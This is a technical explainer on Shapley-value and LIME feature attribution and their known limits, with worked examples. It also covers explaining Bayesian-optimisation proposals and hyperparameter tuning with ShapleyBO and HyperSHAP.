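With $k$ inputs there are $2^k$ subsets: 8 for the test function, 2,048 for the eleven settings in the glycosylation work and over a million for twenty inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond about twenty inputs. Averaging over background points multiplies the number of evaluations. Eleven inputs and 100 background points require about 205,000, which would take 57 hours on a simulator that needs one second per run. A fast surrogate could greatly reduce this time.

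It takes less computation to sample random orders, add the inputs one at a time in each, and average what each input adds. For the test function against the uniform distribution, $x_3$ adds 0 if it comes before $x_1$ and 7.79 if it comes after. With 100 random orders, the score for $x_3$ therefore has a standard error of 0.39, about as large as its lead over $x_2$, and the two inputs would swap ranks in roughly 14% of repeats. Pairing each order with its reverse removes this error here, because $x_3$ comes after $x_1$ in exactly one order of each pair. Some error would usually remain with interactions among three or more inputs, but Chen and colleagues report that such pairing works nearly as well in practice as more complex schemes.

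The background points add a separate error. Even the starting value of 3.5 has a standard error of 0.37 when estimated from 100 random points, and sampling more orders won't reduce that error if the points stay the same.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates all the scores in one regression. It works for any model that can be run on chosen inputs.

1. Choose a number of subsets $S$, and describe each by a row of ones and zeros, where $z_i = 1$ if input $i$ stays and 0 if it is removed.
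2. Compute $v(S)$ for each, normally by independent replacement.
3. Give each subset the weight
$$w(S) = \frac{k-1}{\binom{k}{|S|}\,|S|\,(k-|S|)} .$$
4. Fit $v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ by weighted least squares. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the estimated scores.

The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, so the fit must match them exactly, which guarantees efficiency. Very small and very large subsets also have high weights, because they show an input's effect when almost none or almost all of the other inputs are present. With eleven inputs, a subset of one weighs about 126 times as much as a subset of five. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every subset, and otherwise an estimate that varies from run to run.

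Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on tree models for which they could calculate exact scores. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each subset with its complement converged fastest on the models with 10 and 79 inputs. With 280 inputs, methods that took more samples for the inputs whose contributions varied most did better, probably because many inputs had almost no effect. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) provides ways to detect when the estimates have converged and to calculate their uncertainty. This uncertainty covers only the choice of subsets, not whether the removal rule suits the question.

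### TreeSHAP

Tree models allow a faster calculation. In a tree, each point passes through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds the prediction, and only the inputs used in those splits affect whether the point reaches that leaf. TreeSHAP, described in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), tracks what proportion of all subsets of inputs would reach each leaf, instead of running the model on every subset. Its running time grows with the number of trees and leaves and the square of the depth, rather than exponentially with the number of inputs.

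The two versions of TreeSHAP remove inputs differently. The background version uses independent replacement and is exact for a given set of background points. The path-dependent version needs no background points. When it reaches a split on a removed input, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training points that went each way, which is a rough form of conditional replacement. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) say in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that this version is the most widely used because it is fast, but that it can explain two equivalent trees differently. Their algorithm for it ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as the original on ordinary processors and is now part of XGBoost, a popular package for tree models.

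If an analyst fits the trees to an optimiser's log, each branch's weight is its share of the optimiser's trials. The path-dependent version therefore uses the log as its reference by default, and its scores can go wrong in the same way as in the example with $x_1$ settled at π/2. With the background version, the analyst can instead choose points spread evenly over the range as the reference.

Long running times used to be a good reason to avoid the background version. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), the running time of the standard SHAP package grows with the number of points to explain multiplied by the number of background points, whereas that of newer algorithms grows only with their sum. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the package also limits the background to 100 points. Neither version has sampling error from subsets, but both are exact only for the trees.

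### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model around the point to be explained.

1. Perturb the input many times. For text, this means deleting words; for an image, greying out patches; for numerical settings, moving them by random amounts.
2. Run the model on each perturbed input $z$.
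3. Weight each result by its closeness to the original input $x$, for example with $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ that minimises $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$, usually with a limit on how many inputs it can include.
5. Read the coefficients of $g$.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that separates messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This could not be seen from the accuracy alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

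LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a weighted linear model, and Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME would return Shapley values if it used KernelSHAP's weights. LIME's usual weights favour perturbations close to the original input, while KernelSHAP gives equal weight to subsets that remove one input and subsets that keep only one. LIME's coefficients therefore need not add up to the difference between the output and a reference output.

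With numerical inputs, the coefficients are slopes, and they depend on the size of the neighbourhood. For the test function at (π/2, π/2, π), suppose the perturbed points are plentiful, evenly spread over a box around the point and equally weighted, with $x_3$ going no higher than π:

| Neighbourhood | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking towards the point | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Within 0.3 of the point | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |
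| Within 1 of the point | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| The whole range | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Only $x_3$ seems to matter in a small neighbourhood, and only $x_1$ over the whole range. Neither case shows an effect of $x_2$, although it contributes 7 of the score of 17.74. A slope also can't be read as a contribution, because multiplying the $x_3$ slope of 12.4 by the distance from $x_3 = 0$ gives 39, four times what the score loses when $x_3$ drops to 0.

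Zeros like those for $x_1$ and $x_2$ occur whenever a smooth function reaches a maximum inside the limits on its inputs, because if any slope were not zero, a small step would improve the score. A local linear fit at an optimum therefore mainly picks out inputs stopped by a limit, as $x_3$ is here. This helps in deciding which limit to loosen, but it doesn't show which inputs made the result good.

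Ribeiro and colleagues recommend reporting, with each explanation, how well the linear model fits the perturbed points. Over the whole range, the linear fit explains only 19% of the test function's variance, which is a clear warning. In a very small neighbourhood the fit is almost perfect, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ still get zero attribution.

LIME's results also vary between runs because it draws its perturbations at random. In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) attribute uncertainty in the explanations to the limited number of samples, the random sampling, the linear model's error and noise in the outputs. Their method chooses the perturbations that should reduce this uncertainty most, and reports an uncertainty with each coefficient. More samples narrow the interval around the slope for a given neighbourhood, but they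 can't show whether 12.4 or 0 is the right slope for $x_3$, because that depends on how large a change the user has in mind.

### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report those assumptions with the scores. For the methods in this section, a reader needs at least the following:

- The reference, including the output there. If it is a distribution, the reader also needs to know where the background points came from, and in particular whether an optimiser chose them.
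- The removal rule. "SHAP values" is not enough, since KernelSHAP and the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP treat removed inputs differently.
- The neighbourhood, for a local fit: the distance measure, its width, the units of the inputs and how well the linear model fits there.
- The sample size, meaning the number of subsets, orders or perturbations and the number of background points.
- The estimation error, from repeated runs or a calculated interval, and separately the error of any surrogate at the point explained.

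These details also help when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both explain the same output and inputs, then comparing their removal rules and references, and finally measuring each method's error against a run with a larger budget. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. Even so, some disagreement is unavoidable, according to impossibility results covered in the next section.

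A complete report for the test function could be short: "At (π/2, π/2, π), the output is 17.74 and the Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 6.84, 3.50 and 3.90. The reference is independent inputs uniform between −π and π, with a mean output of 3.50. We used independent replacement and calculated the values for all eight subsets exactly from the formula, without a surrogate or sampling error."

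## What attribution scores do not establish

A complete report of Shapley values shows how the rule divides a difference in output among the inputs. Readers usually want to conclude more, such as which input to change or ignore. Kumar and colleagues cite interviews and a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. The axioms behind the scores don't justify such conclusions. As Sarpong and Commey point out, an axiom describes the attribution method regardless of the model or data, so it can't show how a particular model behaves.

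### High scores and the effect of a change

At the test function's maximum, $x_1$ has the highest score against the uniform reference but the smallest effect nearby. Moving $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.05. The same step in $x_2$ lowers it by 0.07, and an inward step of that size in $x_3$ lowers it by 1.18. The scores do not reflect these local effects because they compare the maximum with settings from the whole range, most of which are far away.

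A score can also suggest changing a feature in the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so someone with $x = 1$, whose output is 2, gets a score of 2. Since the score is positive and $x$ is above average, this person might try to raise $x$, but any change would lower the output.

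Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Suppose someone sees only the scores and has to choose between two descriptions of what the output does as one input varies within a small interval around the point, for example that it rises or that it falls. For any decision rule that uses only the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

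Specificity is the probability of choosing the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, which is another name for satisfying the efficiency axiom.
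- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.
- Some of the reference lies outside the interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with independent replacement are complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional replacement but leave the proof to future work.

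An example with one input shows why the theorem holds. With only one input, completeness alone fixes the score at $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Let the reference be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the point to explain be $x = 0$. One model equals $x$ up to 0.2 and then falls with a slope of −5.25. Another equals $-x$ up to 0.2 and then falls with a slope of −7.25. Both models output 0 at the point and average −1 over the reference, so both give a score of 1, even though the first is increasing at the point and the second is decreasing. Changing the slope beyond 0.2 can give either model any other score without altering it near the point. Linearity extends the argument to more inputs, because such a function can be one term in a sum.

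The theorem rules out a guarantee for the whole class of models, but scores could still be informative about most of the models people use, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For polynomials of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$, they show that under suitable references the score has the opposite sign to the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

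Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To test whether an input matters within a certain distance, an analyst can run the model at points within that distance. They calculate that, if the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% change in output from 5% changes in ten inputs, with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For a single input, three evenly spaced evaluations would be enough under the same assumption, which is practical for most simulators and takes almost no computation on a surrogate.

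A high score still supports some conclusions. With a fixed reference or independent replacement, an input that the function ignores gets a score of zero, so an exact non-zero score proves that the function depends on the input somewhere. If the function is additive, the score also equals the average fall in output when a random reference value replaces the input's current one. When inputs interact, this no longer holds, even with a fixed reference. At the test function's maximum, $x_3$ scores 4.87 against the reference (0, 0, 0), but resetting it to 0 lowers the output by 9.74.

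### Zero scores and irrelevance

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival in the analysis. This inference fails for the test function. At (π/2, π/2, 2.10) the output is 9.95 and the score of $x_3$ against the uniform reference is zero, but raising $x_3$ to π would raise the output to 17.74. The score is zero because $0.1x_3^4$ happens to equal its average at this value of $x_3$.

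Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logic-based definition of relevance. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values keeps the output the same whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

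Their second paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), gives counterexamples with Boolean (0 or 1) inputs. In one, the output copies $x_1$ when $x_3 = 0$ and $x_2$ when $x_3 = 1$. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and the Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ against a uniform reference are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. But $x_3$ is relevant, because fixing $x_2$ and $x_3$ guarantees the output and fixing either of them alone does not. Its score is zero because fixing it at 1 lowers the average output by 0.25 if only $x_1$ is already fixed and raises it by 0.25 if only $x_2$ is, and these two effects cancel.

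The opposite error occurs in a function of four inputs whose output is 1 only if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly two of the other three inputs are 1. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0 because the first three inputs are all 1, so $x_4$ is irrelevant. Yet $x_4$ scores 0.17 and the others score −0.12 each, so the only irrelevant input has the largest absolute score.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that there are Boolean functions of arbitrarily many inputs in which an irrelevant input gets a non-zero score. They don't establish how common these functions are. With four inputs, their lower bound guarantees only 249 among the 65,536 possible functions, although the true number may be much higher. The problem also occurs when outputs aren't Boolean. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a small tree that returns 1 if $x_1 = 1$, and otherwise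 −0.5 or 1.5 depending on $x_2$. At (1, 1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the output but scores 0, while $x_2$ scores 0.25. They also give examples with continuous functions.

One reply is that relevance concerns what guarantees this output, while a Shapley value concerns how the output came to differ from an average. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* and answer that an irrelevant input should have no importance in any sense. They prove that the smallest sets of changes that alter a classifier's output never include an irrelevant input. That is a good reason to use relevance when the aim is to preserve or change a result. It doesn't make the score of 0.17 wrong, because learning that $x_4 = 1$ raises the average output while the other inputs are unknown. The mistake is to read that score as a measure of what this particular output requires.

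Another reply is that the fault lies in the game, the function that assigns a value to each group of inputs, rather than in the Shapley value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", but *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributed the faults solely to that function. The proposed replacement, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) links to Shapley and Shubik's work of 1954, gives a group the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. An input then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the three-input example, the scores become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so $x_3$ no longer gets zero. In the four-input example, the first three inputs get 1/3 each and $x_4$ gets 0.

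For numerical outputs, the new game needs a tolerance, meaning how far the output may move and still count as unchanged. At the test function's maximum, the scores depend heavily on it:

| Tolerance | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| From 7 to 9.74 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| From 9.74 to 16.74 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

With a strict tolerance every input is necessary, so the scores don't show which matters more. As the tolerance grows, the score of $x_2$ falls to zero and then rises again. An analyst who uses the new game must therefore justify the choice of tolerance, much as a user of SHAP must justify the choice of reference.

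Sufficiency is also hard to check for complex models, but Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, can check it on a sample of points. If that sample were an optimiser's log, a set of inputs could count as sufficient just because the search never tried the settings that would change the output. On 11 datasets, the average overlap between the top inputs according to nuSHAP and SHAP ranged from 0 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the datasets with the most overlap. Low overlap shows that the two games differ, but it doesn't show which one suits a user's question.

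A low score means only that the input gets little of the credit for this output relative to this reference. The total sensitivity index is a better guide for deciding whether to drop an input from future searches. If the system is small enough, one can search directly for minimal sufficient sets to find out which settings a particular result needs.

### Equal scores for unequal inputs

Even when no score is zero, the sizes can mislead. An example is Kumar and colleagues' product from the previous section, with $d$ independent inputs that each have mean zero:

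$$f(x) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} x_j, \qquad v(S) = \prod_{j \in S} x_j \prod_{j \notin S} \mathbb{E}[X_j] .$$

Removing any input makes the product zero, so every group except the full one has the value 0. The last input added therefore gets all the credit, and since each input is last in $1/d$ of the orders, each scores $f(x)/d$. With $x = (10, 0.1)$, the output is 1 and both inputs score 0.5, although one is a hundred times as large as the other. Adding 1 to the first input raises the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 11.

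The equal scores can be defended because the inputs are equally important in two senses: setting either to zero removes the whole output, and doubling either doubles it. Kumar and colleagues object to reading the scores as a measure of how much changing each input would change the output. They argue that, for this purpose, the Shapley value is as uninformative here as giving every active input the same share would be for a linear model.

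The equal split also depends on the reference. Against the fixed reference (1, 1), where the output is also 1, the scores are 4.95 and −4.95. These scores show that the first input is above its reference and the second is below it, and that the two effects cancel.

The sizes of the scores have a clear meaning in a linear model with independent inputs, where each score is the input's coefficient times the input's difference from its average. In other models, the sizes are easy to interpret to the extent that the inputs act separately. When inputs interact, reporting the interaction is more informative than dividing it among them. For the product, this would mean reporting that neither input contributes anything alone and that the two contribute 1 together. At the test function's maximum, listing the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$ separately would show that the whole score of $x_3$ depends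 on $x_1$.

### Rankings of correlated inputs

Analysts often compute scores from a model fitted to data and then present the ranking as a finding about the system that produced the data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on such rankings when inputs are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They consider an input's overall importance, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and three properties of a ranking:

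- It is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever that model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties. This is a different property from completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

If two correlated inputs have opposite orders in two of the possible models, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models. A complete ranking must put one input first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it will be wrong for one of them. Caraker and colleagues also checked this proof by computer.

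The conclusion holds only if two such models exist. If the inputs are interchangeable, swapping them in one model gives an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order, and retraining should produce each order half the time. But correlated inputs aren't necessarily interchangeable. If the output depends mainly on one of two moderately correlated inputs, every accurate model may rank that one first. In Caraker and colleagues' synthetic tests, two separately trained models ranked a correlated pair in opposite orders 16 to 19% of the time, well short of half. On a breast-cancer dataset, however, the rate reached 48%, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

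They also estimate how unequal the importances can become. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. Whichever of two correlated inputs the first tree uses takes most of the signal they share, which leaves a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ for the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. If importance is proportional to how often the trees split on an input, the ratio of the two importances is

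$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

which is 5.26 at a correlation of 0.9 and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Their own measurements are much lower. At 0.9, the number of splits differed by a factor of 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep. A corrected formula, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ with $\alpha$ about 0.6, fits the single-split trees better, but it never exceeds 2.5, so the divergence disappears. In a random forest, whose trees don't depend on one another, the ratio should approach 1. None of this affects the impossibility proof, because even a tiny difference can change sign when someone retrains the model.

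Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds and averages each input's importance over them. With 25 models, disagreement between repeated rankings in the synthetic tests fell to 3–4%. Interchangeable inputs end up with nearly equal averages. The analyst should divide the average difference between two inputs by its standard error and report them as tied if the result is below 1.96. One pair in the breast-cancer data still changed order in 30% of repeats with 25 models, so some pairs need many more models.

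The average score across models describes what this kind of model tends to learn from these data. Someone debugging the one model in use needs that model's own scores, which remain correct for it. A stable average also doesn't establish which input matters in the world, because all the models share the same data and any bias in them. If the search always changed two settings together, training more models on the optimiser's log can't separate their effects, but running a few new trials that change only one of the settings can.

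## Explaining why an optimiser proposed a setting or missed a better one

Explaining the search avoids one source of error that arises in explaining the objective. A surrogate only approximates the battery or the chemical reaction, but it is part of a Bayesian optimiser. An analyst can also evaluate the acquisition function at any point without running a trial. An explanation of a proposal will include the surrogate's mistakes, and it should, because those mistakes influenced the proposal.

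### Exploitation and exploration in one proposal

Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration For Exosuit Personalization*, calculate Shapley values for the acquisition function. Their method, ShapleyBO, is best suited to the confidence bound, which for a minimisation problem is

$$\text{cb}(x) = \mu(x) - \lambda\,\sigma(x).$$

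Here $\mu$ is the surrogate's predicted result, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how much the optimiser values uncertainty. The optimiser proposes the point with the lowest value. Because Shapley values are linear, each parameter's score splits into two parts:

$$\phi_j(\text{cb}) = \phi_j(\mu) - \lambda\,\phi_j(\sigma).$$

The first part is exploitation, which favours settings that the surrogate predicts will do well. The second is exploration, which favours settings where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 2 and two parameters each score −5. The first parameter might lower the predicted result by 5 and leave the uncertainty unchanged. The second might raise the predicted result by 3 and the uncertainty by 4, which gives 3 − 2 × 4 = −5. An engineer who wants a good result from the next trial would have reason to question the second parameter's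 value but not the first's.

The split works only if the acquisition function is a sum of a prediction term and an uncertainty term. Expected improvement, another common choice, combines the two in a more complicated formula, so its Shapley values don't separate this way.

Rodemann and colleagues first tested the method on a function with a known structure,

$$f(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} j\,\theta_j^2,$$

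with each parameter between −5.12 and 5.12. They ran 30 searches of 60 evaluations each and averaged the scores. The fourth parameter has the largest coefficient and should matter most. With a perfect surrogate and a proposal exactly at the minimum, the exploitation scores against a uniform reference would be −8.7, −17.5, −26.2 and −35.0. The measured contributions did grow from the first parameter to the fourth. Exploration mattered more early on, and exploitation overtook it as the searches progressed. By the end, the proposed points were less uncertain than average, so the exploration part counted slightly against them.

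A second test added noise whose size depended on the settings. The objective was $\theta_1^2 + 2\theta_2^2$, but the noise depended a hundred times more strongly on $\theta_1$ than on $\theta_2$. The acquisition function included a third term that penalised noisy settings, and by linearity each parameter's score gained a matching third part. On average, $\theta_2$ contributed −158 through the predicted result and almost nothing through noise avoidance, while $\theta_1$ contributed −48 through the predicted result and −87 through noise avoidance. The scores therefore indicated that $\theta_2$ was chosen mainly for its predicted result and $\theta_1$ largely to avoid noise.

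These scores compare the proposal with an average point in the search space. They don't show why the optimiser chose it over the second-best candidate, which may have nearly the same scores. Rodemann and colleagues mention CoExBO, a related system for battery design that makes this comparison easier by offering the user several points with Shapley values for each.

Exploration can also be hard to assign to single parameters. Suppose two parameters each have a low and a high setting, and the optimiser has tried every combination except high with high. If the uncertainty is 1 for that combination and 0 for the others, each parameter gets an exploration score of 0.375, even though the optimiser has already tried both high settings separately. For such a proposal, the list of earlier trials is a clearer explanation than the scores.

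### The exosuit study

Rodemann and colleagues also asked whether the scores could help a person decide when to overrule the optimiser. Their example was a soft exosuit, a wearable robotic device that supports the back. Its two parameters set how much it assists with lifting and with lowering. In an earlier experiment, 15 healthy people had compared settings two at a time, lifting a 2 kg load with each and saying which they preferred. The researchers used these answers to estimate a utility function for each person, which predicts their preference for every setting, and treated it as the truth.

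No person took part in the new study. A second Bayesian optimiser played the human partner, with 90 observations as prior knowledge, whereas the main optimiser started with three. The simulated human also explored more, with $\lambda$ at 200 instead of 20. In each iteration it could accept the main optimiser's proposal or replace it with its own. With the Shapley values available, it accepted a proposal if

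$$\frac{1}{2} < \frac{\phi_{\text{lift}}(\mu)\,/\,\phi_{\text{lower}}(\mu)}{\text{the human's own average ratio}} < 2 .$$

The two had to roughly agree on how much lifting assistance mattered relative to lowering assistance. The study compared this team with the optimiser alone, the simulated human alone, a team in which the human stepped in every second iteration, and a team that applied the same rule to the proposed settings instead of their Shapley values. Each was run 40 times per utility function, with ten iterations per run. The team with Shapley values did better on average than all four alternatives for all 15 utility functions, and the difference was statistically significant for 10.

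This comparison is well controlled because the simulated partner has the same knowledge in every team. The advantage over the team that compared raw settings therefore suggests that the Shapley values carried extra useful information. But the simulated human calculated its own Shapley values and applied the threshold exactly, so the study can't show whether someone wearing an exosuit has any such ratio in mind, would understand the scores or would overrule the right proposals. The 15 people supplied preferences and never saw an explanation. Statistical significance also depends partly on the number of simulated runs, which researchers can increase at will. Rodemann and colleagues call for a user study and for tests of whether the scores stay stable when the kernel or random seed changes.

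### Measuring how a search explores

ShapleyBO explains one proposal at a time, but optimisers often propose many at once, like the batches of 50 in the robot-pushing problem. Nezami and Anahideh offer a set of measurements that work with any surrogate and any acquisition function. Some describe single points or batches, and others the whole search:

- Coverage is the range of values tried for an input, divided by its permitted range.
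- Distance is how far new points lie from earlier trials, either on average or from the nearest one.
- Diversity is how different the points in a batch are from one another. It is calculated as the determinant of a table of their similarities, which is close to zero if two points nearly coincide.
- Stability is the standard deviation of the final result over repeated searches.

They also divide the search space with a decision tree and count how many new points fall in each region. They compute each input's importance separately for exploration, the surrogate's predictions and the objective. In a 60-input problem, the inputs that contributed most to exploration were not those that most influenced the objective.

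The simplest measurements can mislead. Coverage depends only on the lowest and highest values tried, so the 27-trial grid on the test function has perfect coverage of all three inputs even though every trial scores 0. Average distance can't always distinguish a new point from a repeated one. If a single input has been tried at −π and π, a new trial at 0 and a repeat at π are both an average of π away from the earlier trials. Distance to the nearest earlier trial is a better measure of novelty, because it is π for the new trial and 0 for the repeat.

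Nezami and Anahideh use their measurements to explain why one acquisition function beat another. On the robot-pushing problem, a batch version of the confidence bound found better results than a batch version of expected improvement, which they attribute to its exploring more as the search went on. The confidence bound also did better on a six-input test function, but there expected improvement explored more in the later iterations, and they attribute its worse result to exploring too much. Both explanations could be right, since problems differ in how much exploration they need. But each comparison used a single starting set, and greater exploration is used to explain a better result in one case and a worse result in the other, so the explanation needs a further test. One test would be to change the amount of exploration within the same acquisition function and see whether the result changes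 as predicted.

They also use a hypervolume score intended to show how well a batch balances exploration and exploitation. For each point, it multiplies the gap between the predicted result and a poor reference value by the gap between the uncertainty and a high reference value. As they define it, the second gap grows as the uncertainty falls, so batches that explore less score higher. Anyone who uses the score should check the sign of the uncertainty term first.

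### Four games for a tuned system

The measurements so far show how an optimiser searched, but not whether it missed something better. HyperSHAP, which Wever and colleagues developed for hyperparameter tuning, addresses this with Shapley values for four different games. Let $f$ be the performance, $x^0$ the default configuration and $x^*$ the configuration to explain. As before, $S$ is a group of inputs and $\bar S$ the rest. The value of a group in each game is

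$$\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{ablation}}(S) &= f(x^*_S,\, x^0_{\bar S}),\\
v_{\text{sensitivity}}(S) &= \text{Var}_{x_S}\big[f(x_S,\, x^0_{\bar S})\big],\\
v_{\text{tunability}}(S) &= \max_{x_S} f(x_S,\, x^0_{\bar S}),\\
v_{\text{bias}}(S) &= f(\text{optimiser's result when it tunes only } S) - v_{\text{tunability}}(S).
\end{aligned}$$

Ablation, the game described earlier, divides one configuration's improvement over the default among the inputs. Sensitivity measures how much performance varies when the inputs in $S$ change, and tunability measures how good performance could become by changing them. Optimiser bias is the gap between the best possible result and what a particular optimiser achieved.

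Wever and colleagues show the difference between sensitivity and tunability with two parameters. The first can be 0 or 1, and the second any whole number from 0 to $m$. The performance is the number of parameters set to their best values, which are 1 and $m$. A random setting of the first parameter is right with probability 1/2, and a random setting of the second with probability $1/(m+1)$. Something that is right with probability $q$ has variance $q(1-q)$, so the sensitivity scores are

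$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{m+1}\Big(1-\frac{1}{m+1}\Big) = \frac{m}{(m+1)^2}.$$

With $m = 9$, the second parameter's sensitivity score is 0.09, little more than a third of the first's. But tuning either parameter from a default of (0, 0) gains one point, so both tunability scores are 1. The second parameter's sensitivity is low only because most of its values are equally bad. If the default is the best configuration, both tunability scores drop to 0, while the sensitivity scores stay the same. A developer deciding what to tune would want the tunability scores.

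A further problem with the sensitivity game is that it can give an input a negative Shapley value, because it holds the inputs that aren't being varied at the default instead of averaging over them. If the default is the test function's maximum at (π/2, π/2, π), varying $x_1$ alone produces a variance of 57.7, because $x_3$ stays at the value where $x_1$ has most effect. Varying both produces a variance of only 7.7. Adding $x_3$ therefore lowers the variance, and its Shapley value is −21.6, which is meaningless as a measure of importance. Tunability scores can't be negative, because being able to tune one more input never lowers the best possible result.

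Comparing games can also show that a setting matters even when its ablation score is low. For a language model's training settings, the ablation game assigned most of the improvement to the initial learning rate. But in the tunability game, the learning rate and the optimiser's momentum were equally important, with a negative interaction. Tuning either would have brought much of the same gain, and the search happened to tune the learning rate.

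### Detecting a handicapped optimiser

To test the bias game, Wever and colleagues built two optimisers with known faults and ran them on a neural-network tuning problem with seven hyperparameters. One tuned each hyperparameter separately, trying 50 random values for each. Its scores were small for individual hyperparameters but showed clear interactions, as expected from an optimiser that handles each setting well but misses good combinations. The other could not change weight decay, the most important hyperparameter on that dataset. Weight decay and interactions involving it received clearly negative scores.

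The test function illustrates the same faults when the default is (0, 0, 0). One optimiser could tune each input separately from the default and then combine the results, which would leave $x_3$ at 0 because $x_3$ has no effect while $x_1$ is 0. Another could tune well but never change $x_1$.

| Inputs that may change | Best possible | Tunes separately | Never changes $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
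| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 10.74 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| all | 17.74 | 8 | 7 |

The optimiser that tunes each parameter separately falls short only when both $x_1$ and $x_3$ may change, by 9.74, so the whole shortfall is an interaction. The optimiser that never changes $x_1$ has a shortfall of 1 from $x_1$ alone, plus the same interaction of 9.74. Shapley values split the interaction equally between $x_1$ and $x_3$, which obscures this difference. Both values are −4.87 for the first optimiser, while for the second they are −5.87 for $x_1$ and −4.87 for $x_3$. An engineer who saw only these values might look for a nonexistent fault in how the second optimiser handles $x_3$. The bias game is therefore much more useful when interactions are shown separately, as in Wever and colleagues' graphs.

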